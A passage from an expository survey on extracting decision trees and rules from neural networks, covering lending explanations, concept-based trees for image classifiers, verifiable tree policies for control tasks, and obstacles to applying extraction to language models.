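Agreement on the decision does not guarantee this. The lender's first network approves an applicant who has a steady income and either no large debt or a home. A shorter tree might leave out the test for a home and refuse everyone with a large debt. It would agree with the network on seven of the eight possible applicants. One of the seven has a steady income, a large debt and no home, and both models refuse this person. In the tree, the debt is the only reason for the refusal, so paying it off appears to be the only remedy. The network would also approve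 this person if they had a home. The tree therefore omits one way to reverse the refusal, which is the kind of information the Court recommended.

A tree can also test the wrong factor. If a network relies on age, the tree may test years of employment instead, because the two usually rise together. The applicant would then receive a reason that did not affect the decision. The substitution would also hide the use of age, which US law restricts in lending.

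A lender can reduce these risks by checking each explanation against the network. If the tree implies that a smaller debt would have led to approval, the lender can lower the debt in the application and run the network once more to see whether the decision changes. This does not prove that the tree includes every important factor, but it prevents the lender from recommending a change that would not have led to approval.

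### Rudin's objection and the reply

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on such checks. She points out that an explanation that agrees with a black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that an explanation that always agreed would make the black box unnecessary. The exact trees for ReLU networks are a partial exception, since they always agree with the network but are usually too large to read.

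Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler model to the scores and concluded from it that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that the simpler model may have misrepresented how COMPAS uses age and criminal history, so it could depend on race even if COMPAS does not. People can therefore draw serious conclusions about a system from a surrogate that works differently.

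Rudin denies that black boxes are usually much more accurate than readable models when the data have meaningful features. If they were, the objection would matter less. Where many models predict about equally well, at least one is likely to be readable. The 2026 NeuroRule experiments fit this view. Short rules evolved directly from the labels, without any network, were only 1.1 to 2.4 points less accurate than the networks on ordinary patients, and more accurate on extreme ones. However, three benchmarks with small networks cannot settle the question, and TREPAN's results show that networks can have a larger lead over greedy tree learners. Finding the best readable model can also take a lot of computation.

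Supporters of extraction can reply that a lender or hospital can use the network only to produce the rules, then discard it and make decisions with the rules. This meets Rudin's main objection, because the rules are no longer an explanation of some other model. It also simplifies the legal position, since the reasons come from the procedure that the lender actually applies. The rules' fidelity to the network no longer matters, but they need testing against real outcomes. The lender would still have to identify the rule that decided a particular case, because sending an applicant the full list could fail the Court's test of a concise explanation.

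This reply is sound, but it reduces the network to a means of training an interpretable model, so extraction has to produce better rules than direct training does. TREPAN's heart disease tree did, but in the 2026 experiments the network made no consistent difference once the rules were short. A lender or hospital with its own data should therefore also train a readable model directly, and use the extracted one only if it does better on new cases.

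Rudin's proposal does not help an auditor who has to examine a black box that a bank or hospital already uses. The auditor can still use an extracted model to decide what to investigate, provided they confirm each finding on the original system.

### Use in practice

There is very little published evidence that lenders or hospitals use extracted rules. The credit and clinical experiments, from Baesens and colleagues (2003) to Kodavanti and colleagues (2026), used existing datasets, and none of the papers reports that a bank or hospital adopted the rules. Kodavanti and colleagues write that doctors could verify and edit short rule sets, but they did not test this with doctors. Lenders seldom publish how they score applicants, so some may already use extracted rules. No published trial has shown that extracted rules improved lending decisions or patient care.

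## Can trees over concepts explain image classifiers?

Loan and patient records consist of named features, so a person can understand each test in an extracted tree, but a person can learn little from a test on one pixel of a photograph. Suppose a tree for handwritten digits tests whether the pixel in row 10, column 14 is dark, and the stroke of a 1 passes through that pixel. If the digit moves three pixels to the right, the test gives the opposite answer, although the image still shows a 1. Soft trees on raw pixels have the same problem.

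Some researchers therefore build trees over the patterns that the network's later layers detect. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), each sliding filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that peaks wherever the filter's pattern appears. When an object moves, the peak moves with it, but the filter's total activation changes little, so a test on this total usually has the same result. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) reports that early layers of one image model capture colours and simple textures, middle layers objects, and late layers whole scenes. A tree over the later layers can thus test for concepts, properties a person can name, such as "grass" or "wing".

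### Decision modes built from object parts

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, first train the filters to detect parts of animals. An ordinary filter often responds to a mixture of parts and textures. They add a filter loss, which rewards a filter for having one peak when its part is in the image and for staying inactive otherwise. The filter settles on a part without any labels. They then build a tree from the bottom up:

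1. For each image of the animal, write the network's score as a weighted sum of filter activations. The layers after the filters are piecewise linear, so each image has its own weights.
2. Give each image its own leaf directly below the root.
3. Merge two similar nodes. The merged node gets one shared set of weights, which leaves out unimportant filters.
4. Repeat until merging no longer helps. The algorithm rewards trees that distinguish the animal from other images and have few nodes directly below the root.

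Each node describes a decision mode, a way of using parts that several images share. One mode might rely on the head for standing birds and another on the wings for flying ones. To place a new image, the algorithm gets that image's weights from the network and follows the most similar nodes, rather than applying a test at each node. The survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018) notes that the tree is meant to explain predictions, not to classify.

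Zhang and colleagues trained networks to distinguish images of one kind of animal from random images. The table shows averages over 30 kinds of animal for VGG-16, a 16-layer network whose own accuracy was 96.7%.

| Level of the tree | Nodes | Accuracy | Fit of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.8 | 94.4% | 0.23 |
| 5th | 31.6 | 89.0% | 0.30 |
| 10th | 69.1 | 88.7% | 0.36 |
| 100th | 402.1 | 88.7% | 0.65 |
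| Leaves | One per image | 87.8% | 1.00 |

The last column compares the tree's estimate of each filter's contribution with the actual contribution, with 1 being a perfect match. The five nodes at the second level classify almost as well as the network, but their estimates are wrong for most filters. Only the leaves match perfectly, because each describes a single image. Zhang and colleagues do not report fidelity, but the two accuracies imply that it is between 91.1% and 97.7% at the second level.

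The method also changes the network before explaining it, and the filter loss does not work with residual networks, a common design in which connections skip layers.

### Rules over filters

Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, extract rules from a CNN without retraining it:

1. Run the training images through the network and compute each filter's total activation for each image.
2. Call a filter "true" for an image if this total exceeds the filter's average over all the images, and "false" otherwise.
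3. Learn a tree that predicts the network's answer from these truth values, and turn each path into a rule.
4. Look at the ten images that activate each filter most strongly, and name the filter by hand.

ERIC was tested on photographs of five kinds of road scene, three kinds at a time. Across the ten combinations, the networks averaged 87.9% test accuracy and the rules 78.3%. Each rule set had 25 to 36 rules with 127 to 197 conditions in total, and used at most 56 of the last convolutional layer's 512 filters.

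One rule classifies a scene as a street if it contains a crowd and no grass. Another classifies it as a desert road if it contains grass but none of three kinds of tree pattern. These rules would be poor general definitions, but they are reasonable for a network that only has to distinguish deserts, forests and streets. They can also explain errors. The network misclassified one forest road as a desert road, and so did the second rule, probably because the image had too few trees to activate the tree filters.

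In *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024) replaced ERIC's tree learner with one that produces an ordered list of rules with exceptions, such as "a bird flies unless it is a penguin". They also tried retraining the network so that only a few filters respond strongly to each class. The table gives fidelity, with the total number of conditions in brackets.

| Images | Network accuracy | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD, retrained network |
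|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 89% (52) | 93% (28) | 93% (12) |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 82% (118) | 85% (49) | 87% (16) |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 65% (171) | 67% (131) | 70% (30) |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 39% (208) | 46% (131) | 49% (65) |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73% (626) | 75% (418) | 85% (99) |

The rules from the retrained networks were 92%, 86%, 67%, 44% and 85% accurate, in the same order. The 2026 survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* says this kind of retraining often makes the rules more than 60% smaller. But the rules then describe the retrained network, not the original.

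Fidelity drops quickly as similar classes are added. With ten kinds of room, all three rule sets disagree with the network more than half the time. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to the information lost when each filter's activation is reduced to a yes or no. Fidelity is much higher on the traffic signs, which have more classes but clearer outlines.

The rule learner can also fail when there are many classes. Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023) found in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* that a leading symbolic learner failed on tasks with 200 classes, whereas a network whose layers represent rules could still learn them.

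### Neural-backed decision trees

Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, turn only the network's final layer into a tree. This layer has one list of weights per class, and a class's score is a weighted sum of the features from the layer before it. The method works as follows:

1. Merge the two classes with the most similar weights into a group, and keep merging classes and groups until a single tree contains them all.
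2. Give each internal node the average weights of the classes below it.
3. At each node, compute a score for each branch and turn the scores into probabilities.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each path, as in a soft decision tree, and choose the class with the most probable path.
5. Train the network further, with an extra loss that rewards it for giving the correct class a probable path.

Without the last step, the tree and the network can predict different classes. Suppose the network's scores are 4 for dog, −2 for cat, 2 for car and 1.5 for truck, so it predicts "dog". A node's score is the average of the class scores below it, which is 1 for the animals and 1.75 for the vehicles. The tree therefore assigns the vehicles a probability of 68%. Car gets 42% and dog gets 32%, so the tree predicts "car".

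Wan and colleagues measured this effect with a smaller network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes. The network's accuracy was 75.9%. The tree's accuracy was 61.9% without the extra loss and 77.1% with it. The next table shows results for larger networks.

| Dataset | Classes | Original network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 97.62% | 97.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 82.09% | 82.97% |
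| TinyImageNet | 200 | 67.65% | 67.72% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 77.23% | 76.60% |

Unlike ERIC and NeSyFOLD, the method keeps almost all of the network's accuracy with 1,000 classes. Most of the gain on CIFAR-100 comes from the extra training, after which the network's ordinary final layer reached 82.87% accuracy, almost the same as the tree.

The tree has one leaf per class, so the ImageNet tree has 999 internal nodes, each with weights on many unnamed features. Wan and colleagues do not report the tree's fidelity to the original network. Given the accuracies of the tree and the network on ImageNet, fidelity could be anywhere from 53.8% to 99.4%.

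Wan and colleagues also tested the explanations on people. In one survey, participants saw three images and had to find the one that the model had misclassified. Those who saw the tree's intermediate decisions succeeded in 237 of 600 cases, and those who saw heat maps of important pixels succeeded in 87. Guessing would succeed in about 200 cases, so the tree was only slightly better than chance, and the heat maps were misleading. Wan and colleagues emphasise that the tree led to nearly three times as many successes as the heat maps.

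In another survey, participants classified heavily blurred images with the help of two models. They agreed with the tree in 52% of cases, although it was right in only 30%. Wan and colleagues present this as improved trust, but much of that trust was misplaced.

### How filters and nodes get their names

A rule over filter 269 is useful to a reader only if someone can say what the filter detects. Townsend and colleagues found clear names for many filters, such as "crowd" and "walls", but were unsure about others. They called filter 269 "TreesMisc" because they could not identify what its images had in common. They suggest that a network may use concepts that have no name yet.

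A filter's name can be clear but still wrong when a rule applies it. Townsend and colleagues name a filter from the ten images that activate it most, but in their rules the filter counts as true whenever its activation is above average. For example, a filter might respond most strongly to crowds, and more weakly but still above average to parked bicycles. A rule using that filter would then indicate a crowd in a street with only bicycles.

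Padalkar and colleagues automate the naming of filters with images in which people have labelled every pixel with an object. For each filter, the algorithm takes the ten images that activate it most strongly and measures how much of the highlighted area each object covers. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, the filter might be named "cabinets or doors". This measure favours large objects, because a filter that responds to a lamp may also highlight the wall behind it. A looser setting adds more objects to each name. They found that names then matched new images more often, but they counted a match if any one of the named objects was visible, so names with more objects automatically score better.

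*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses a similar check for features in a bird dataset, looking for attributes that a feature's top images share.

Wan and colleagues name tree nodes with WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns. A node above "dog" and "cat" becomes "mammal", their closest shared category. But the network groups classes by appearance, so it may put birds with planes because both appear against the sky. WordNet also has no suitable category for pencils and wires, which are both cylindrical. Wan and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 tree on objects from 71 classes it had not seen in training. The node named "animal or vehicle" sorted 74.8% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so the name is informative but far from exact.

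Vision-language models, which process both images and text, can suggest names without a fixed list, but they can also make errors of their own. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) tested explanations of eye images with a simple model that predicted how strongly each concept would register after parts of the image were changed. The predictions were generally better for concepts that a segmentation model outlined in the image than for those that a vision-language model expressed in words, partly because words may not correspond to a precise region.

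Even a low rate of naming errors adds up over the conditions in a rule. ERIC's best rule set has about five conditions per rule. If each name is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right only 59% of the time.

### Vision transformers and sparse features

Many recent image classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information among all the patches at each layer. They have no filters that match local patterns as a CNN's do. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) reports that its method links concepts to the right object parts in CNNs but highlights much more diffuse areas in a vision transformer.

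In *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) replace the transformer's final layer with 128 new units. They train these units to output values close to 0 or 1, to be mostly off, and to respond similarly to images of the same class. NeSyFOLD's rule learner then uses these units instead of filters.

| Images | Standard transformer | Transformer with rules | Rules | Conditions |
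|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kinds of room | 98% | 99% | 3 | 3 |
| 5 kinds of room | 90% | 98% | 5 | 5 |
| 10 kinds of room | 76% | 94% | 10 | 14 |
| 43 traffic signs | 99% | 98% | 43 | 51 |

The gain on ten rooms is surprisingly large, because they include pairs as similar as bedrooms and hotel rooms. The rules are short because there is roughly one unit per class. For three kinds of room, they read:

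1. If the "bed" unit is on, the room is a bedroom.
2. Otherwise, if the "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range" unit is off, it is a bathroom.
3. Otherwise, if the "refrigerator" unit is on, it is a kitchen.

Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that some of these names can mislead, since only the "bed" unit responds clearly to one object.

Researchers can look for concepts without changing the classifier by using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the classifier's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this technique, already common for language models, to vision transformers. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders made the features behind a transformer's decision much easier to isolate. But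 Sharma (2026) found in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* that some features matched recognisable aircraft structures and others mixed several meanings.

Rules over these features could also be long. *Line of Sight* (2025) needed up to 100 sparse features to approximate a model's internal representation of an ImageNet class well, although 20 were enough to steer the model almost as effectively. At 20 conditions per class, rules for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would have 20,000 conditions in total.

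*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) scales to ImageNet by explaining one prediction at a time. It ranks the features in the last layer by how much each contributes to the predicted class, then adds up the contributions in that order until this class has the highest score. The median number of features needed was one for a ResNet, three for a standard vision transformer, and four and seven for two other networks. These counts leave out evidence against the class, so a short list does not mean the decision was simple.

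Each selected feature becomes a true-or-false condition with a separate threshold for each class. Geng and colleagues blur parts of the image until they find a region that, when blurred, makes the condition false. This links the feature to something visible, but one name may not fully describe it. In one network, a single feature helped explain predictions in 534 of the 1,000 classes.

In two of three tasks in an experiment with 465 people, the explanations helped participants predict a classifier's answers significantly better than two earlier concept methods did. In the third task, distinguishing kit foxes from red foxes, no method helped more than giving no explanation. Geng and colleagues use the conditions to explain predictions, not to classify images, so their method does not provide a readable substitute for an ImageNet classifier.

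### The unexplained detectors

The main objection to all these methods is that they explain only the last step. The rule "If there is a bed, the room is a bedroom" explains little about a network if nobody knows how it recognises a bed. ERIC and NeSyFOLD leave all 13 of VGG-16's convolutional layers unexplained when they extract rules from the last one. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a tree gives less insight when its intermediate decisions are network predictions. Padalkar and Gupta's transformer is an extreme case, because training the units to separate the classes moves most of the classification into the detectors. A shorter rule set may therefore mean only that the detectors do more of the classification.

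One response is to extract rules for the detectors too. Townsend and colleagues added earlier layers to ERIC one at a time, but accuracy fell and the number of conditions grew exponentially. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) instead looks for circuits that connect concepts inside vision transformers.

A stronger reply is that people can test a detector without explaining it. When a lender applies a rule about income, an applicant can check the income figure against a payslip without knowing how the lender measured it. Similarly, a researcher can count how often a "grass" filter is active in images with and without grass, or blur the grass to see whether the filter turns off. If the filter passes these tests, the rules show how the network uses grass to decide. That can be enough to find a fault, as with the forest road that had too few trees.

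This reply works only for detectors tested on the kinds of images the network will process. Blurring also creates images unlike those in the training data, so the network may react to the blur. And even if a filter turns off when the grass disappears, it may be responding only to the colour green.

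## Can extracted trees stand in for control policies?

A control policy repeatedly observes the state of a system and picks an action. Unlike a classifier's answers, these actions influence which inputs come next. If a tree replaces the network and picks a different action even once, it may reach a state that the network never visited. High fidelity on the network's recorded states is no evidence of how the tree will behave there.

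Suppose a tree disagrees with its network in 1% of the states the network visits, every disagreement is a mistake, and an episode (one run of the task) lasts 200 steps. The tree has only a 13% chance of completing an episode without a mistake. If it gets back to familiar states after each mistake, it makes about two per episode. If it never recovers from the first, it acts correctly for 86 steps on average and wastes the other 114. If it also disagrees with the network in every unfamiliar state, its fidelity is only 43% over its own episodes, compared with 99% on the network's recorded states.

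Over 20 steps instead of 200, the same tree would waste only two steps on average, so an episode ten times as long wastes 58 times as many. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the loss can grow with T²ε, where *T* is the length of the episode and ε the error rate on the expert's states. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case. Mistakes do less harm in many real systems. If the expert could recover within a few steps of any mistake, the loss need only grow in proportion to *T*.

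### An elevator controller

Craven tried TREPAN, which grows a tree by querying a trained network, on a network that Crites and Barto had trained to control four elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. The network outperformed the best hand-designed rules. To decide whether a car should stop at the next floor or continue, it estimates a Q-value for each action. The Q-value is the total future reward expected if the car takes that action now and the best actions afterwards. The reward depends on how long passengers wait.

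Craven recorded 16,623 of the network's decisions during 30 simulated hours of downward traffic, and TREPAN extracted a tree with four internal nodes and 14 conditions. The tree's decisions matched the network's in 89.4% of states in new downward traffic, 90.8% when passengers also travelled up, and 91.9% with twice as much upward traffic. The tree is small enough to read. One of its rules, for example, is that an elevator car heading up to any floor from 2 to 9 always continues.

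When one action had a clearly higher Q-value, the tree nearly always chose the same action as the network. Most disagreements were in close cases, where the network's estimates implied that the choice would make little difference to passengers. Craven suggests adding a third class, "either", for these. But all the test states came from episodes that the network controlled, so the experiment does not show how long passengers would wait if the tree ran the elevators.

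### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, an algorithm that collects training data from the tree's own episodes and gives more weight to the decisions that matter most. The first idea comes from DAGGER, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed for imitating an expert. VIPER works as follows:

1. Run the network for several episodes, and record each state with the action the network chooses.
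2. Draw a training sample from the recorded states, picking each state with a probability proportional to the cost of a wrong action there.
3. Fit a tree to this sample with CART.
4. Run the tree, and have the network label every state the tree reaches with the action it would have chosen.
5. Add these states to the earlier ones, and return to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

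The weight of a state *s* is

V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the expected reward if the network stays in control and the second term is the expected reward after the worst possible action. Suppose a network is balancing a pole on a cart. When the pole is nearly upright, the best action might lead to a future reward of 100 and the worst to 98, for a weight of 2. When the pole is about to fall, the values might be 100 and 5, for a weight of 95. VIPER would draw the second state almost 50 times as often. If a network provides only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of Q-values.

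Bastani and colleagues use an artificial game to show that how often a policy agrees with the network is a poor guide to how well it performs. A player starts in the middle of a corridor. An exit one step before the left end is worth 300 points, the left end is worth nothing, and the right end is worth just under 300. The network walks left and takes the exit. A policy that always goes left differs from the network in only one choice in an episode of 300 steps, but it misses the exit and scores zero. A policy that always goes right differs at almost every step of its walk and scores over 299.

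They also prove that weighting by cost gives a better performance guarantee than DAGGER's. The proof requires a type of loss function that decision trees do not have, so it does not cover VIPER itself. The evidence for VIPER is therefore experimental. In the video game Pong, where a perfect score is 21, it needed far smaller trees than DAGGER:

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
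| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The network plays from images of the screen, but the tree takes a few numbers as input, such as the ball's position and speed, so someone has to provide a program that extracts those numbers from the images.

On a cart-pole task, a tree with a single test kept the pole up for all 200 steps. Ding and colleagues' hardened soft trees had failed quickly in a similar game, but this result shows that one-feature tests can work if the algorithm fits them as hard tests from the start. Harder tasks need much larger trees. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size.

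Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, limited their extracted trees to 1,024 leaves. The trees nearly matched the networks' rewards on simple tasks such as cart-pole (488 against 500), but not on half-cheetah (5,023 against 8,898) or a walking robot (1,815 against 3,917). They then pruned the least-visited nodes from the trees and restored any whose removal lowered the reward too much, because a rarely visited node can be crucial. On a lunar-landing task, pruning from 1,024 leaves to 32 lowered the average reward only from 237 to 206, but the results were noisy, and a tree with 121 leaves scored only 137.

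### What the proofs cover

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove properties of them. Each leaf prescribes one action, so if the controlled system follows linear equations, its movement is linear within each leaf's region. A solver can then search for a starting state that leads to failure, and if none exists, the policy is safe.

Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that VIPER's 31-node tree never loses at a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. The tree had played perfectly in every test. They only needed to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, since the same argument then applies again. The solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. They fixed this in two separate ways, by adding a test at the top of the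 tree and by making the paddle one unit longer. For each repaired system, the solver proved in under five seconds that it never loses.

The original network did not fail from that starting point, so the fault was specific to the tree. The proof applies only to the repaired tree. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the network had other faults.

Their other results are more limited. For cart-pole, they proved only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, using a linear approximation of the physics. Neither the tree nor the network reliably returned the pole to upright, so to prove that property they extracted a new tree from a classical controller. The proof covers a small region around the upright position. For the full version of Pong they had no equations of motion, so they measured how far a state could change before the tree picked another action.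 This took under three seconds for each of five states. A verification tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of them and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

*VESPA* (2026) verifies trees by following whole sets of states. It starts with a box of possible states, cuts the box along the tree's splits so that each piece has one action, moves each piece forward one step, and repeats this for a chosen number of steps. If no piece touches an unsafe region, the policy is safe for that many steps.

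### Trees for a team of drones

Verification is harder when several policies interact. *MAVIPER* (2022) extended VIPER to several agents, and *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) added the messages agents send one another. Its networks control simulated drones searching for three targets on a 20 × 20 grid.

A separate CART tree was fitted for each drone to 100,000 state-action pairs, described by 50 hand-designed features such as the distance to the nearest target. With five drones and a maximum depth of 15, each tree has about 1,800 internal nodes and the average fidelity is 97.9%. Increasing the depth to 20 gives about 4,200 internal nodes per tree and a fidelity of 98.3%. The features matter more than the depth, since trees that used only the drones' raw observations reached a fidelity of 78.2%.

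Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a probabilistic model and used PRISM, a program that calculates how likely such a model is to satisfy a given property. The model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five for safety. The table compares some of the results with 10,000 simulated episodes of the original networks.

| Property | Requirement | Tree model | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
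| Any drone crosses the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep a safe distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Team finds at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Team finds all targets in 200 steps | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The other failure was a requirement that drones take on different roles, which the model met with a probability of 68.8% instead of 75%.

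These are not proofs about the networks, or even strict proofs about the trees. To avoid modelling all the drones at once, Farooq and Iqbal examined them in pairs and estimated the behaviour of the others from simulations. They put the possible error at 0.08 percentage points per pair. Five drones form ten pairs, so the collision risk could be as high as 1.1%, slightly above the limit. They write that the total for seven drones stays well below 1%, which cannot be right, because they calculate a possible error of 1.68 points.

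They also derive a bound on how much riskier the networks could be than the trees. The bound multiplies the 2.1% disagreement by 200 steps, which allows the probability of a collision to rise by 4.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound is useless here, as they acknowledge. The evidence that the networks are safe comes from the simulations, which could have been run without the trees.

### An explanation or a checkable program?

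A person can follow one of a drone's decisions, which takes at most 15 tests, but can't keep five trees with 1,800 tests each in mind. The trees in Piltaver and colleagues' reading experiments had no more than 11 leaves. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about VIPER, whose trees always provide the rules behind an action but are too hard for people to work through when they are deep. Farooq and Iqbal call their full trees "verifiable artifacts" and suggest that auditors read only extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions.

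Large trees like these are best regarded as programs that a solver can check. This is useful if the tree will control the system, because any proof then applies to the controller itself. If the network stays in control, a proof about the tree is only indirect evidence about the network.

A small tree can also control a system well while explaining its network poorly. The 100-leaf tree in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* often chose a different action from its network, yet it kept a simulated grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for the network. The network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the power lines were, and the tree on how the substations were connected, so an engineer who read the tree to understand the network would draw the wrong conclusion about what the network responds to. The tree probably did better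 because the network was only partly trained and sometimes chose worse actions at random, while the tree always chooses the same action in the same situation. The tree was not entirely safe, since in one episode it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit.

### Training the tree as the controller

If a tree will run the system, researchers can train it directly on the task instead of extracting it from a network. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called SYMPOL. The tree always acts using hard, axis-aligned splits, but training adjusts them using the slope of a smooth function that stands in for them. The table gives average rewards, where higher is better.

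| Policy | Cart-pole | Lunar landing | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 | 241 | −191 |
| Tree trained directly | 500 | −57 | −323 |
| Tree extracted from network, depth 8 | 476 | −150 | −854 |
| Soft tree | 500 | −124 | −310 |
| Soft tree after hardening | 128 | −221 | −1,343 |

The directly trained trees did better than the extracted ones on these tasks and were much smaller, averaging about 50 nodes rather than 292. They were still far worse than the network at lunar landing. Ringer and Tokic's extracted tree, with up to 1,024 leaves, scored 233 on that task.

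A small tree also exposed a fault in an agent that had learned to cross a room to a goal without stepping in lava. The agent always succeeded, but its tree showed that it was only following the wall and avoiding lava, not looking for the goal. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They retrained it with random positions, and the new tree did head for the goal.

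Hardening a soft tree can reduce performance less than it does in the table. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* trains a soft tree to choose yearly work on steel bridge girders, and gradually sharpens its splits during training. In a separate classification test, this reduced the accuracy lost in hardening from 7 percentage points to 0.05. After hardening, the method removes splits whose weights are all negligible, branches that no input can reach, and splits that lead to the same action on both sides.

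The bridge policy began with 1,023 splits and ended with one. If s₁ is the share of the girders in the best of four conditions and s₂ the share in the second best, the rule is to repair when

5.72s₁ − 0.663s₂ ≤ 3.88

and otherwise to carry out routine maintenance. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the average lifetime cost was 1,594 units, compared with 1,577 for the soft tree and 1,541 for a neural network trained on the same task. In a second set of episodes, the rule cost 1,591, and two conventional planning methods cost 1,759 and 2,133. The comparison does not include a tree extracted from the network, so it does not show which route produces the better tree.

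Because this rule is the controller, engineers can change it and test the result. Requiring major rehabilitation whenever more than 10% of the girders are in the worst condition lowered the cost from 1,591 to 1,561. But even a single oblique split is easy to misread. The second term of the formula hardly matters, and in practice the rule is to repair unless roughly 70% of the girders are in the best condition. The paper suggests instead that maintenance may be enough when the best condition is more common than the second best. Yet with 60% of the girders in the best condition and 20% in the second best, the left side of the formula is 3.30, so the rule calls for repair.

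## Why has extraction not scaled to language models?

The inputs to the bridge policy are measured quantities, such as the share of girders in good condition. A language model instead takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers have extracted rules from parts of language models and from models retrained to do one classification task, but no published set of rules reproduces the open-ended text that a whole model generates.

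### Tokens and vocabularies

A single word reveals little about a text. The word "bad" counts against a film in "a bad film" but not in "not bad at all". In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model into separate classifiers for several tasks, then tried to imitate each one with a weighted sum of 16 words. This reproduced 92.3% of the decisions on whether a text message was spam, where a few words are often decisive. It reproduced only 62.3% of the decisions on tweet sentiment and 61.0% of those on toxic comments. Always giving the classifier's more common answer would have matched 56.2% and 57.2%, respectively.

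Pedagogical methods also need suitable queries. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^301 texts of 64 tokens. If TREPAN drew each token independently, as it draws the features of a patient, nearly every query would be gibberish. A node deep in a tree may need texts that meet an unusual combination of conditions, and these may be hard to find even though real text is plentiful.

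The outputs cause a similar difficulty. A tree with one answer per leaf needs at least 50,257 leaves to produce every token in GPT-2's vocabulary, and even then it wouldn't give the tokens' probabilities. Extraction loses fidelity with far fewer classes. Gao and colleagues' best rules matched a voice-command classifier in 99.3% of cases with three kinds of command, but in 86.5% with seven. When a model writes text, each token it picks becomes part of its next input, so the mistakes of an extracted tree or rule set can compound, as they do in control tasks.

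### Many weak cues

Computing the majority vote of 21 yes/no inputs already requires a huge decision tree, and language models add up many more cues than that. Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and feedforward layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Researchers call the hidden units of the feedforward layers neurons.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that runs only a few groups of neurons, called experts, for each token. In each layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and switched off the rest. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. The network is sparse relative to its size, but a rule with 320 conditions for every layer would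 be far too long to read.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has many more neurons. If this trend continues, a reader would have more neurons to follow in a larger model.

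Individual facts are also spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can make sense of each contribution, but a short if-then rule would leave most of them out.

### Attention depends on the text

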